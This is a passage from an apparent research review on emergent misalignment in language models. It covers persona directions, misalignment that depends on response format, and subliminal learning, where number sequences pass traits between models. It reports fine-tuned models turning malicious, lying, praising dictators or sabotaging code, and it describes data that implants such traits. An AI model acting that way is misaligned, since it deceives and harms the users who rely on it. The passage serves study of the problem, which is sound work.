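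No one seems to have published results from running OpenAI's persona-feature tests on models like Woodruff's, but Li and colleagues made a related measurement in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The misalignment directions from training on unpopular tastes and on bad medical advice had an average cosine of 0.80, which suggests that the two kinds of training have much the same effect. When they rewrote the tastes as code, with a function that returns the sentence about the recorder, the cosine with the medical direction fell to −0.12.

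### Misalignment that depends on format

Dickson (2025) also found that misalignment in open models depends on response format. The effect was small in absolute terms, with an overall misalignment rate well under 1%, according to Nadaf.

Li and colleagues found a much larger effect from changes that should not matter. They added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight usual questions and had four misaligned models answer the altered versions. The average spread in evil scores across versions of the same question was 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model.

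A character could explain some dependence on format. A programmer who sabotages software may be pleasant in conversation, so the malice would show more in code. It is much harder to imagine a person whose morals depend on a stray syllable at the end of a question. A defender of the character account could reply that the characters are human-like even though the way the model selects them is not. On this view, the model infers its character afresh from each prompt, and stray tokens disturb the inference.

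Nobody seems to have looked for a persona feature behind these changes, though Li and colleagues tested whether a misalignment direction could predict them. For added tokens, the correlation between the model's position along this direction and its evil score was 0.69 in one model, 0.34 in another and −0.06 in a third. If a single persona direction were responsible, it should have predicted the scores in all three. A direction they fitted to evil scores on other questions did better, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.75.

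Such sensitivity has also suggested an explanation of emergent misalignment that doesn't involve personas. According to Nadaf, Wyse and colleagues (2025) attribute the misalignment to the model following instructions more readily and perceiving hostile intent in them.

### Traits in number sequences

Cloud and colleagues reported the coupling that is hardest to explain with a character in *Nature* in 2026. They found that when a model with a trait writes data that has no apparent connection to that trait, such as number sequences, a second model can acquire the trait by training on the data. This is called subliminal learning, and Vetter and colleagues note that it is one interpretation researchers have given of emergent misalignment.

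Some number data is less neutral than it looks. Rao and colleagues point out that the number sequences known to cause emergent misalignment include 666, 420 and 13, which are associated with evil, drugs and bad luck. A model might well infer something about an author who keeps choosing 666.

Associations like these are a poor explanation for subliminal learning in general. One of the differences Woodruff lists is that the data on unpopular tastes causes misalignment across different base models, which implies that subliminal learning depends on the two models having the same starting point. If the numbers described a character, any model trained on similar human text should be able to detect it. The dependence on a starting point suggests that the link lies in the weights the two models share.

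This explains how the trait reaches the second model, but not what happens afterwards. Suppose the numbers transmit rudeness and the second model also starts to lie. The numbers might have transmitted both traits separately, or only the rudeness, with the lying coming from a character the model adopted. Researchers could investigate this by checking whether persona features become more active in the second model, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

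### Why comparison with people settles so little

Couplings that match those in people are not strong evidence for the character account, because they are also likely on the other accounts. If features become neighbours by appearing together in text, spillover would produce many human-like couplings even if the model had no representation of a person. Erosion would produce some too, because developers train models not to be rude, dishonest or cruel, and people who have one of these traits often have the others.

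Hindsight makes the matches look more impressive than they are. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict emergent misalignment in a preregistered survey, though a malicious programmer seems an obvious explanation once we know that training on insecure code can make a model praise dictators.

A coupling that people don't show is not decisive either, because the model may have learned it from a fictional character, as it did with Ducky. On the mixed account, the coupling could also come from accidental links between the mechanisms that produce a character's behaviour. Some mismatches between models and people may also come from the judges or questionnaires.

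Researchers can test a proposed character by predicting what else it would do. If unpopular tastes cause misalignment because they suggest a provocateur, expressing them with embarrassment should cause much less misalignment. If they cause it simply because the model represents them close to toxic features, the embarrassment should make little difference.
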